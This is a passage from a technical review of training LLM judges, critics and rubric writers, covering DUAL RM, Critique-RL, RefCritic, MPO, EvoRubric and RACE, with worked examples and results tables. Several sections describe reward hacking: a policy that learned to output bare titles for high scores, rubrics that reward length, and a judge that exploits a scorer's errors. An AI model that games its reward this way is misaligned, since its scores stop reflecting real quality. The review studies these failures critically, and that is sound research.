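$$\text{Direct} = \hat s_+ + \hat s_- \qquad\qquad \text{Relative} = \hat s_- - s_-$$

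$$\text{Consistency} = \begin{cases} \hat s_- - s_- & \text{if } \hat s_+ > \hat s_-,\\ \hat s_+ - \hat s_- & \text{if } \hat s_+ < \hat s_-.\end{cases}$$

Direct adds up the scores of the revised answers. The original scores are the same for every rubric, so this ranks rubrics by their total improvement. It ignores the judge's verdict. Relative counts only the improvement in the answer that the judge ranked lower, since that answer should have more errors to correct. Consistency does the same if the preferred answer still scores higher after revision. If the order has reversed, the score is negative.

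Suppose the original answers score 12 and 8, and the judge prefers the first under both of two rubrics.

| | First answer | Second answer | Direct | Relative | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 | | | |
| Revised under rubric A | 13 | 11 | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Revised under rubric B | 9 | 14 | 23 | 6 | −5 |

Rubric A scores higher under Direct and Consistency, while rubric B scores higher under Relative. Rubric B improved the weaker answer more than A did, but it also made the stronger answer worse, which Relative doesn't measure.

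Consistency can also reject a rubric that improves both answers. If a third rubric led to scores of 14 and 15, it would win easily under Direct (29) and Relative (7). Consistency would give it −1, because the originally weaker answer now scores higher than the stronger one. If the weaker answer had scored 13.9 instead, the rubric would have earned 5.9. Consistency can therefore penalize useful advice, since a judgement that finds the one serious error in an otherwise excellent answer may well lead to a revision that scores higher than the other answer.

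Liang and colleagues nevertheless chose Consistency for GRPO training, after an experiment on RewardBench with a 32-billion-parameter judge. They ranked the judge's rubrics by each formula, then measured the judge's accuracy with the rubric at each rank. Accuracy had varied little with the order in which the judge proposed the rubrics. After ranking, the top rubrics did much better than the bottom ones, and accuracy declined most smoothly under Consistency. Increasing the number of rubrics from 10 to 60 raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 93.2%. A simple majority vote over several rubrics was less reliable, helping on ordinary chat and safety questions but hurting on reasoning and harder chat questions, perhaps because some rubrics conflict.

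Some of the benefit of ranking rubrics may come from agreement with the scorer rather than from better criteria. A judgement gets a positive Consistency score only if its verdict matches the scorer's order of the revised answers, so picking the highest-scoring rubric tends to pick a judgement that agrees with the scorer. Having 60 rubrics to choose from makes finding such a judgement more likely.

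### The missing prediction

The paper's introduction defines the meta-reward differently, by the gap between the improvement the judge predicts and the change the scorer measures. This definition is inspired by a theory of human cognition in which people learn from the difference between what they predicted and what happened.

None of the three formulas includes an expected improvement. The judge supplies a verdict and two revised texts, but doesn't predict how much better the texts will be. Rewarding accurate predictions could favour a different rubric from rewarding large improvements. If the judge had predicted a 3-point rise for the weaker answer under each rubric, its error would be 0 for A and 3 for B, so scoring by prediction error would favour A. Relative favours B because B's rise is larger. DUAL RM rewards judgements that lead to higher scores, in some cases only if the verdict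 holds up, but it doesn't teach the judge to predict the effects of its advice.

### Training the judge on the score

Liang and colleagues use the meta-reward in three kinds of training. In all three, the judge plans a list of rubrics, selects one, and judges the answers by it.

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It generates several judgements of each pair, keeps the one with the highest meta-reward, and trains the judge to imitate it.

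The DPO variant pairs judgements whose meta-rewards differ by more than 20 points on the scorer's scale. Rubrics A and B differ by only 8 points under Consistency, so they would not make a pair. Some training rounds use pairs with different rubrics, to improve the judge's planning. Others compare several judgements that apply the same rubric, to improve the reasoning.

The GRPO variant combines the meta-reward with a reference label. Within a group of judgements of the same pair, it rescales the meta-rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\tilde r_i$ is the rescaled value for judgement $i$, the reward is

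$$r_i = \begin{cases}\beta(\tilde r_i + 1) & \text{if the verdict matches the label,}\\ \beta\,\tilde r_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is by default the average reward that plain label matching would give.

A right verdict with the lowest meta-reward therefore earns $\beta(0+1) = \beta$. A wrong verdict with the highest meta-reward earns $\beta \times 1$, which is the same. Here is a made-up group of four judgements, two of them right, so that $\beta = 0.5$:

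| Verdict | Meta-reward | Rescaled | Reward | Advantage | Advantage, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | 4 | 0.75 | 0.875 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −1.41 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | +1 |

Training neither encourages nor discourages the wrong verdict in the top row, even though the label marks it as wrong. A wrong verdict can never earn more than a right one, but RM-NLHF and EnGRICH keep a clear gap between the two. The overlap does the most harm when the scorer is mistaken, because a wrong verdict is then more likely to have the highest meta-reward.

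The formula also lets the judge learn when all four verdicts are right. Plain label matching would reward them equally, but DUAL RM's rewards can vary between 1 and 2, so training can favour the judgement that led to the best revision.

### How much comes from the scorer?

The main experiments train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model as the judge and use a scorer of about the same size from the Skywork family. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which both test how well reward models choose between answers. In the columns marked "scorer's pick", the judge applies ten rubrics to each pair of answers, and only its verdict under the rubric with the highest meta-reward counts.

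| Training | RewardBench | RewardBench, scorer's pick | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, scorer's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | – | 65.7% | – |
| SFT | 83.6% | 88.3% | 67.5% | 80.7% |
| DPO | 86.1% | 89.4% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| GRPO | 88.4% | 91.1% | 72.9% | 77.4% |

GRPO raised accuracy on RewardBench by 6.2 points, and letting the scorer choose the rubric added another 2.7. About three-fifths of the gain from GRPO came from one of the benchmark's four parts, the harder chat questions, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 82.0%. Liang and colleagues note that this part favours shorter answers.

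The table doesn't show how much of the 6.2 points came from the meta-reward, because every judgement also earned credit for matching the label. Liang and colleagues don't report training the same judge with GRPO on labels alone, which would be needed to separate the two effects. They compare their judge with J1 and RM-R1, which scored 85.7% and 85.2% at similar sizes, but those judges started from different models and were trained on different data.

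The SFT judge combined with the scorer achieved the best result on RM-Bench. The scorer added 13.2 points to that judge and only 4.5 to the one trained with GRPO. On this benchmark, GRPO training helped less than having a good scorer choose among the weaker SFT judge's rubrics.

The scorer is also more accurate than the whole system. On RewardBench it reaches 96.4% by itself, with no rubrics, judgements or revisions, while the whole system reaches 91.1%. Someone who only wants to know which answer is better would do well to use the scorer alone. The judge does give written reasons, but training it requires a more accurate reward model, so this is a weak solution to the problem of endless judges.

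Liang and colleagues address this by trying weaker scorers. They took the GRPO-trained judge and had five different scorers choose among its rubrics:

| Scorer's own accuracy | Judge's accuracy with that scorer's picks |
|---|---|
| No scorer | 88.4% |
| 74.5% | 89.5% |
| 84.4% | 89.9% |
| 88.8% | 89.9% |
| 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 96.4% | 91.1% |

The 74.5% scorer is much less accurate than the judge, yet the judge did slightly better with its help, so the benefit can't come only from copying a stronger model. But the gain is just 1.1 points, and a majority vote over the same ten judgements would have been a useful comparison. The detailed results for the 84.4% and 88.8% scorers are identical on three of the benchmark's four parts, which would be an odd coincidence for two different models.

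This test covers only the choice of rubrics after training. The strongest scorer had already supplied the meta-rewards during training, so it remains unknown whether a judge could learn well from a weak scorer. Training with a weak scorer would be a harder test, because the judge can learn to exploit the scorer's errors.

The method still depends on people, because the GRPO reward uses a preference label for every pair and the scorer was also trained on preference data. Liang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for continuously needing human annotation, but they recommend continuing to collect preference data to improve the scorer and then the judge.

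### A test with images and video

Omni-RewardBench tests judges on six combinations of text, images and video. The judge in this experiment was trained only on text, so the benchmark can show whether its skill carries over to the other media. The model scored 72.18% before training, 70.06% after SFT and 74.51% after GRPO, an overall gain of 2.33 points. Liang and colleagues report an improvement of about 4 points because they measure from the lower score after SFT.

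Most of that gain came from the benchmark's one text-only part, where accuracy rose from 75.95% to 83.88%. The improvement transferred only slightly to other media. Accuracy on the five parts with images or video rose by an average of 1.2 points, and it fell slightly on video questions with written answers.

This experiment also provides little evidence about how well the judge chooses rubrics. During GRPO training, Liang and colleagues replaced the judge's own rubrics with reference ones, and in the test the judge received rubrics that people had written. The experiment instead measures how well the judge applies a good rubric it is given.

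### Critics trained on the revisions they cause

Other researchers have trained models to write critiques, using the quality of the resulting revisions as the reward. In programming and mathematics, this reward doesn't have to depend on another model's evaluation.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CTRL. A fixed model writes a program, a critic comments on it, and the fixed model revises it. The critic earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Before this reinforcement learning, the critic learns to imitate critiques that a model wrote with access to the test results.

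On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 7.88% on its first attempt. Revising with its own critiques, without any training as a critic, raised this to 8.36%. The critic trained only by imitation did no better, because it broke almost as many correct programs as it repaired. After reinforcement learning, the critic raised the success rate to 11.76%, and five rounds of criticism and revision raised it to 16.24%. Five rounds also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.61% to 25.45%. These scores are low by current standards, but they count programs that pass tests, so the gains are firmer evidence than a rise in a reward model's score.

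Reinforcement learning had much less effect on the critic's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. A combined measure of this ability rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation, and then only to 69.1 during reinforcement learning.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine this weakness in mathematics. They tried rewarding a critic for the correctness of the revised answer, or for the change in correctness. For a given original answer, these two rewards differ only by a constant, and both made the critic too cautious. It protected correct answers but didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. With a third reward, which gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one, the critic asked for changes too often.

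A made-up case shows how the third reward goes wrong. Suppose half of the original answers are right and the critic can't tell which. If it always advises changes, the revisions repair 30% of the wrong answers and ruin 40% of the right ones.

| Critic's advice | Share of final answers that are right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never change anything | 50% | 0.10 |
| Always make changes | 45% | 0.21 |

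The reward favours the policy that produces more wrong answers. A critic that could recognise the right answers would leave them alone and avoid this trade-off.

Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. At first it earns a reward only for correctly saying whether an answer is right. Then the reward becomes the correctness of the revision, plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving far from the critic that came out of the first stage. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, the results were:

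| Critic | Right answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, verdict stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Imitation accounts for 7.3 of the 11.7 points gained, so reinforcement learning contributed less. Still, the critic trained in both stages did better than one trained on revisions alone or verdicts alone. The CTRL result here comes from *Critique-RL*, whose developers had less reason to tune a rival method. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found a similar pattern for critics of web pages. Rewarding correct verdicts first and adding a reward for helpful revisions later worked better than using either reward alone or mixing both from the start.

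A critic can also have the reverse problem, giving accurate verdicts but useless advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate critiques of mathematical solutions. Its verdicts on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition, were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before training. But answers revised using its critiques were right 15.0% of the time, compared with 14.5% using the untrained model's critiques. Many of the trained model's critiques reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, or pointed out an error without explaining how to fix it.

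RefCritic gives the critic 1 for a correct verdict and adds a bonus if the critic rejected a wrong solution. The bonus is the share of eight solutions revised using the critic's advice that are right. If three are right, the critic scores 1.375, and if none are, it scores 1. If it accepts the wrong solution, it scores 0. Unlike under DUAL RM's formula, a wrong verdict always scores lower than a right one.

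Tang and colleagues also ran the comparison missing for DUAL RM. They trained a critic on verdicts alone, then continued training it either with the same reward or with the bonus for revisions. The table shows the share of correct answers after revision.

| Continued training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdicts and revisions | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

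The revision reward added between 1.3 and 2.1 points. Tang and colleagues didn't run the verdict-only continuation for a stronger starting model. Adding the revision stage to that model raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered it on the other two tests. Rewarding revisions therefore seems to help modestly, and the benefit may shrink as the starting model improves.

### Improvement without a correct answer

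For essays and advice, a person or a model has to judge whether the revision is better. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, use a 72-billion-parameter model. Each critique leads to five revisions, and the model compares each with the original answer in both orders, for ten comparisons in total. The critique's reward is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the revision, with a tie counting as half. If the model prefers the revision in seven comparisons, calls one a tie and prefers the original in two, the reward is 0.75.

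Yu and colleagues compared this with asking the same large model which of two critiques is better, a method closer to a meta-judge. GPT-4 preferred the revised answer in 84.3% of cases when the critic, Llama 3, was trained on revisions, 72.9% when it was trained on preferred critiques, and 75.8% when it had neither kind of training. This measure resembles the reward for training on revisions, so that method was likely to have some advantage. Human raters also compared revisions of 200 answers and preferred those from the critic trained on revisions by 47.5% to 27.0%, with the rest tied. They preferred its critiques by only 38.0% to 29.5%, which suggests that the critiques people prefer aren't necessarily the ones that help a model revise.

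Training on revisions also raised the critics' accuracy on RewardBench by 4 to 8 points for all five starting models, although they hadn't been trained to choose between answers. This supports the idea behind DUAL RM better than DUAL RM's own results do, because the critics received no separate reward for matching a preference label. Part of the gain could still come from the large model's preferences passing into the smaller ones.

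Yu and colleagues also tried different models for comparing answers during training, which Liang and colleagues did not do. Most choices gave similar results, even when the critic itself compared the revisions. The least accurate model produced the worst critic, but the most accurate model didn't produce the best one.

It is riskier to measure a rubric's effect with the rubric itself. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write rubrics for medical questions. Part of the model's reward is the average improvement when a policy revises its answers with the new rubric, as measured by an existing reference rubric. In a variant for data without reference rubrics, the new rubric is used to measure the improvement instead. A rubric could then score well by requiring something trivial that most answers lack, such as a closing reminder to see a doctor. Answers would fail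 that requirement before revision and meet it afterwards, whether or not they had become better.

On the benchmark related to the training data, the variant did almost as well as the full method: its policy scored 34.0% of the available points, compared with 36.6%. On a second medical benchmark, the full method raised the policy's score from 45.7% after imitation training to 60.5%, while the variant lowered it to 41.7%. The variant also drops a reward for resembling the reference rubric, so self-measurement may not be the only cause of its lower scores.

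Whether a rubric improves answers may also be the wrong test if the rubric is used to choose between them. For example, the criterion "cites a study that doesn't exist" can identify the worse of two medical answers, even if the model revising that answer can't find a real study to replace the false one. *C2* (2026) tests rubrics by whether they help a reward model judge correctly, and trains that model to ignore rubrics it judges unhelpful. On RM-Bench, this raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points over reasoning reward models trained on the same preferences.

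## Scoring and rewriting rubrics while the policy learns

A rubric that helps a judge choose between a policy's current answers may be useless a few hundred training steps later, because the policy learns to satisfy it. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu et al., 2026) gives the example of a person with diabetes who asks how to store insulin. The starting rubric gives 10 points for explaining that unopened insulin belongs in the fridge and opened insulin usually keeps for up to 28 days at room temperature. It gives 7 points for a warning about sunlight and heat, and deducts 10 for wrongly saying that insulin can be frozen. During training, the system added criteria, including one worth 7 points for giving different storage times for different types of insulin, since one type keeps for up to 56 days.

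Here are made-up scores for groups of four answers to this question:

| Stage and rubric | Scores | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training, starting rubric | 17, 10, 7, 0 | +1.39, +0.25, −0.25, −1.39 |
| Later, starting rubric | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Later, with the added criterion | 24, 24, 17, 17 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

In the second row, every answer gets full marks, so GRPO gets no training signal. Researchers call this saturation. Only two of the answers give storage times by type, but the starting rubric has no criterion for that.

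Identical scores can also mean that the answers are nearly identical, in which case no rubric should separate them. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often all the answers in a group got the same score during a training run. Between 27% and 32% of groups had identical scores at the checkpoints up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000, even though the run was also training the model that wrote the rubrics. In a later run with their own method, the rubrics were much more often too easy than too strict. Of the groups with identical scores, 95.5% had every answer at 0.8 or more out of 1, and 2.2% had every answer at 0.2 or less.

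*EvoRS* (2026) lists two further risks of training with explicit criteria. The criteria can expose shortcuts for the policy to exploit, and a fixed list can miss new kinds of answers that appear as the policy changes.

### Meta Policy Optimization: rewriting the rubric

Kim and colleagues call their method Meta Policy Optimization, or MPO. Its meta reward model is the one that rewrote a rubric after a missing essay had scored 3 out of 5. After every 10 batches of 64 essays, it works through three steps:

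1. **Analysis.** It reads the task, some recent answers, the current rubric and the scores, and looks for wrong scores, loopholes and missing criteria.
2. **Refinement.** For each sampled answer, it drafts a new rubric, with more criteria, fuller descriptions, examples or a wider range of points.
3. **Merging.** It combines the drafts into one rubric, which the reward model uses until the next rewrite.

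One pass through 26,013 essay prompts allows 40 rewrites of the rubric. Neither the reward model nor the meta reward model is trained, so only the rubric's text changes on the reward side. The policy, a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, is trained with PPO.

GPT-4o compared the resulting essays in pairs, and Kim and colleagues converted its choices into Elo ratings. Both MPO runs shown here used a meta reward model with 72 billion parameters. The two columns come from separate sets of comparisons, so ratings can be compared only within a column.

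| Rubric used to train the policy | 32B reward model | 72B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 794 | 889 |
| Starting prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Prompt refined with GPT-4o, then fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| Expert's prompt, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Starting prompt, rewritten by MPO | 1168 | 1244 |

With the 72B reward model, MPO leads the fixed starting prompt by 133 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 68% of comparisons. Its lead over the expert's prompt is much larger but less informative, because the training run with the expert's prompt collapsed. The policy learned to write only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity", and the reward model often gave this 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed, but they used the same random seed, so they don't show how often this would happen. With the 32B reward model, the expert's prompt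 was the best of the fixed prompts.

MPO's own runs also sometimes produced bare titles or essays in Chinese, but later rewrites closed those loopholes. With the 72B reward model, MPO outscored a prompt that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs, 1064 to 1003.

When Kim and colleagues scored the same 1,000 essays with successive versions of the rubric, later versions gave lower marks. Lower marks leave more room for improvement, but a lower average doesn't by itself mean the scores separate good essays from mediocre ones. Most of the meaningful changes to the rubric came in the first 5 to 10 rewrites.

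MPO did less well on summaries of US legislation, where its policy scored 1079, ahead of the fixed starting prompt at 953 but behind the prompt refined with GPT-4o at 1149. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may favour policies trained on a rubric it helped to write. If so, the preference isn't consistent, because on essays a prompt refined the same way did slightly worse than the starting prompt. MPO's summaries shared more words with human-written ones, but word overlap is a poor measure of quality.

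All the Elo ratings depend on GPT-4o, and no human raters checked them. Two other tests don't use GPT-4o. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the MPO policy's verdicts matched the community's 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the fixed starting prompt. On competition mathematics, MPO scored 50.4% and the fixed prompt 48.8%. These gains are smaller than the essay results suggest, particularly in mathematics, where a general rubric has less to add to a check of the final answer.

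MPO adopts each rewrite without testing it, but some later systems limit how much a rewrite can change. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a permanent set of criteria alongside the set it revises. *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight towards criteria that the policy often fails, and rewords ambiguous ones while keeping their core meaning.

### Training the model that writes the rubric

Several systems from 2026 go further and train the rubric writer with reinforcement learning, which requires a score for each rubric. Two of them have similar names, EvoRubrics and EvoRubric.

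In EvoRubrics, Ding and colleagues have a policy write several answers to a question while a rubric writer produces several rubrics. A judge scores every answer under every rubric. Each answer earns its average score, and each rubric earns

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(r_{\text{disc}} + r_{\text{div}} + r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{cons}}\big).$$

- $r_{\text{disc}}$, for discrimination, is the standard deviation of the answers' scores under the rubric.
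- $r_{\text{div}}$, for diversity, measures how much the rubric's criteria differ from one another in meaning.
- $r_{\text{align}}$, for alignment, is the judge's rating of how closely the rubric resembles a reference rubric.
- $r_{\text{cons}}$, for constructiveness, is the average improvement under the reference rubric when the policy revises its answers using the new one.

The policy and the rubric writer are two sets of adjustments to one base model, and both train at every step. The judge (DeepSeek-V3.2) and the reference rubrics stay fixed.

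On hard medical questions from HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% for a policy trained on the fixed reference rubrics. Saturation may not explain the difference, because a policy that earns 28% of the points still has many criteria left to satisfy, at least on these hard cases. Training on the fixed rubrics also lowered the policy's score on a general chat test from 7.50 to 6.04 out of 10, so that run may have damaged the policy in some other way. Each experiment ran only once, and the judge that supplied the training scores also graded the tests.

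Guan and colleagues use one model, with different prompts, as both policy and rubric writer. For each question it writes eight answers, reads them, and then writes four sets of extra criteria to add to a fixed starting rubric. A frozen copy of the original model acts as a meta-verifier and rejects criteria that are factually wrong, irrelevant or redundant, much as a meta-verifier for proofs rejects imaginary errors. Another frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, applies the remaining criteria to the answers. The main part of a rubric set's reward is

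$$R_{\text{gen}} = \tilde\rho + r_{\text{meta}} + r_{\text{disc}} - p_{\text{num}} - p_{\text{len}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{meta}}$ is the share of criteria that pass the meta-verifier, and $r_{\text{disc}}$ is $r_{\text{meta}}$ times the share of passing criteria that separate the answers. The agreement term $\tilde\rho$ is $r_{\text{meta}}$ times the correlation between this set's scores and the average scores from the other sets, with negative correlations counted as 0. The last two terms penalize too many criteria and very long output.

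Suppose a set has ten criteria, eight pass the meta-verifier, and six of those eight separate the answers. Then $r_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.8 and $r_{\text{disc}}$ is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. If the correlation is 0.5, $\tilde\rho$ is 0.4 and the total is 1.8 before penalties. A criterion counts as separating the answers if even one answer differs from the rest, so exaggerating differences doesn't raise $r_{\text{disc}}$.

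The system stores useful criteria for each question and removes any that every answer now satisfies. In the insulin example, it would eventually remove the criterion about storage times. The starting rubric always remains part of the policy's reward.

Across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 56.3, compared with 52.9 for a policy trained on a fixed rubric and 53.2 for one trained with an untrained rubric writer. At 14 billion parameters, the lead was 2.1 points. These figures are averages over three training runs. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different family than the models used in training.

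### Doing without outside labels

Ding and colleagues' method requires reference rubrics. Two other systems are meant to train a rubric writer with no human labels and no stronger model, apart from a small frozen judge.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, train one 8-billion-parameter model as policy and rubric writer in turn, with 50 steps in each role. A rubric for question $q$ earns

$$R = 0.7\big[J(q, r, a^+) - J(q, r, a^-)\big] + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}},$$

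where $r$ is the rubric, $J$ is the score from a frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters, $a^+$ is the better answer and $a^-$ the worse one. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives the two answers 0.9 and 0.5 under a valid rubric, the reward is $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58$. This replaces the 1-or-0 reward of an earlier version, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*.

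The method usually pairs an answer from the current policy with one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and labels the newer answer as better on the assumption that training has improved the policy. Li and colleagues describe two other sources of pairs. In one, the policy guesses the question from a good answer and then answers its own guess, which gives a less relevant answer to the original question. In the other, the policy answers once with a rubric in view and once without. The paper describes mixing all three sources as the default, but in its ablation table the main result comes from the first source alone, and the mixture scores lower.

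Training changed the style of the rubrics. One question asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the rubric writer listed five general criteria of equal weight, such as using a correct method to find the maximum. After training, it gave 80% of the weight to one criterion, that the answer is 144. A small judge can check that easily, but the rubric writer has to solve the problem first, and if it gets the wrong number, the rubric rewards the wrong answer.

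The policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for one trained on rubrics written by GPT-4.1 and 59.7% for one trained with a leading discriminative reward model. Yet that reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, while the trained rubrics with their small judge scored 46.0%. Accuracy on fixed pairs was again a poor guide to the resulting policy's performance.

Chen and colleagues' method, Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution (RACE), builds on this design but chooses when to train each role, and on what. When a group's scores are spread out, the policy trains on it. When the scores are close together, RACE checks whether the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they don't, it discards the group. If they do, it treats the rubric as having failed and stores the answers that the rubric scored highest and lowest. RACE switches to training the rubric writer once enough groups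 have been saturated for long enough, and switches back when the writer stops improving.

A new rubric's reward compares the gap $m$ that it produces between the two stored answers with the old gap $m_{\text{old}}$:

$$S = \text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

"Clip" means that results above 1 count as 1 and results below −1 count as −1. If the old rubric gave the answers 0.90 and 0.88, and the new one gives 0.80 and 0.76, then $m$ is 0.04 and the reward is $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$. If the new rubric reverses the ranking with the same gap, the reward is −0.8. When the old gap was 0.05 or more, a rubric that reproduces it earns the maximum, so separating the answers further does not increase the reward.

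The judge is the same frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model. RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM. None of the eight involves open-ended writing, where answers are hardest to check and rubrics are most needed.

### How much comes from training the writer

These systems change several things at once, so their main results don't show whether training the rubric writer helps. A better test keeps the rest of the system the same and leaves the rubric writer untrained.

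| System | Test | Writer trained | Writer untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | HealthBench, hard questions | 36.6 | 29.1 to 34.5 |
| Guan and colleagues | HealthBench, held-out questions | 45.1 | 41.6 |
| Guan and colleagues | LLMEval-Med | 53.8 | 49.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Average of twelve benchmarks | 69.3 | 67.5 |

The range for Ding and colleagues covers their five ablations, one of which freezes the writer by removing all four rewards. They report that the frozen writer still did better than the fixed reference rubrics, so some of the advantage over those rubrics did not come from training the writer.

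Guan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, since their figures average three runs. Their untrained variant drops the rubric writer's reward from training but keeps everything else, including the meta-verifier and the stored criteria. The writer can still change a little because it shares its parameters with the policy. On HealthBench, the full system beats a separate untrained writer by 5.6 points, and training the writer directly accounts for 3.5 of them.

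Li and colleagues' average gain comes entirely from two programming tests, where scores rose by 12.5 and 10.1 points. On the other ten tests, the policy trained with the learned rubrics was 0.2 points worse on average, and on AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended answers, it scored 42.2% against 45.9%. The average also moved by similar amounts for no clear reason in other ablations. With judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, it was 69.3%, 66.5%, 67.1% and 69.0%.

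In Chen and colleagues' ablations of RACE, the average fell most, from 73.0% to 70.8%, when the policy trained on the groups that RACE normally filters out. Choosing rubric-training pairs at random instead of from failed groups lowered it to 71.4%. Filtering the policy's groups and choosing pairs from failed groups both seem to help, but the paper doesn't report a version with a frozen rubric writer, so neither result isolates the effect of training the rubric writer.

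RACE didn't eliminate saturation either. About a quarter of groups still had identical scores, down from 44% in the earlier run, with no clear trend over training. But the average standard deviation within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064 between steps 50 and 700, so the rubrics were still getting worse at telling the policy's outputs apart.

### Is separating answers a safe target?

A wide spread of scores helps a policy learn, but a rubric can produce one from any feature that varies between answers, such as length. The criterion "has at least 300 words" will separate the answers to almost any question. Once the policy learns to write 300 words, every answer passes, and the rubric writer can recover its reward by raising the minimum to 400. Repeating this prevents saturation, but the answers get longer without getting better. MetaRM's difference loss had the same weakness.

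Ding and colleagues rely on the other parts of their reward to prevent this. For example, a length rubric might score 0.5 for discrimination and 0.2 for alignment, while a medical rubric scores 0.2 and 0.8. If they score equally on diversity and constructiveness, the medical rubric gets the higher reward, because its two scores total 1.0 against 0.7. The variant for data without reference rubrics loses this protection, because it has no alignment reward and measures improvement with the new rubric itself. Ding and colleagues also warn that a policy and rubric writer built on the same base model may amplify shared biases.

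Guan and colleagues have the meta-verifier look for such criteria directly. For medical questions, its instructions list six reasons to reject one, including rewarding extra length with no clinical value and requiring an irrelevant format. Three people with experience of medical rubrics checked the stored criteria for 20 questions at the end of training:

| | With meta-verifier | Without |
|---|---|---|
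| Stored criteria | 157 | 192 |
| Reward length for its own sake | 0 | 10 |
| Require an irrelevant style | 2 | 10 |
| Conflict with medical facts | 4 | 30 |
| Invalid for any reason | 8 (5%) | 75 (39%) |

Without the meta-verifier, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12% after the first pass through the data to 39% after the fourth. False or redundant criteria were more common than length criteria. The policy's score on LLMEval-Med fell to 47.8, below the 49.3 it scored before any training. Keeping the meta-verifier but removing the reward for discrimination cut the HealthBench score from 45.1 to 38.9.

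The meta-verifier, a frozen 8-billion-parameter model, agreed with the human checkers only 78.5% of the time, and the share of invalid criteria still rose from 1% to 5% over training. The agreement term $\tilde\rho$ adds little protection, because four rubric sets from one model could agree perfectly while all favouring long answers. Still, the policy showed no sign of padding. The same three people compared its answers on 50 medical questions with those of a policy trained with an untrained rubric writer, and found its answers more concise in 54% of cases and less concise in 10%. A separate penalty on answers over 4,096 tokens may have contributed to this.

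The reward used by Li and colleagues depends on which answer is supposed to be better, so a rubric that favours length gets no reward unless the preferred answers tend to be longer. But the preferred answer is usually the newer one. If the policy has started to write longer answers, length will separate new from old, and a rubric that favours length will score well. The formula has no penalty for this. The trained rubrics do seem to capture more than such shortcuts. On health questions, their rankings agreed with those from experts' rubrics on 58.4% of pairs, up from 53.0% before training. On research questions, agreement rose from 57.2% to 59.3%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the agreement is still low.

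In RACE, the old rubric decides which answer counts as better. If it slightly preferred the longer of two answers for a bad reason, a new rubric earns its reward only if it keeps that preference. Chen and colleagues check that the answers differ in wording and meaning before using them to train the rubric writer. This check keeps the writer from inventing differences between near-copies, but it doesn't show whether the differences matter.

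Human writing can supply an outside reference, but it isn't a complete safeguard. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a language model revises the prompt for writing rubrics so that the rubrics score research paper sections written by experts further above those written by a model. It is told to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A rubric could still widen it by penalising phrases the model often uses. Testing on new papers wouldn't expose this if the model uses the same phrases there.

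The adversarial test by Dai and colleagues would be more direct, because in it a model tries to write a useless answer that satisfies the rubric. A few hundred words of padding would expose a criterion that rewards length. None of the four reward formulas for rubric writers includes such a test.

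## Whether every judge needs another judge

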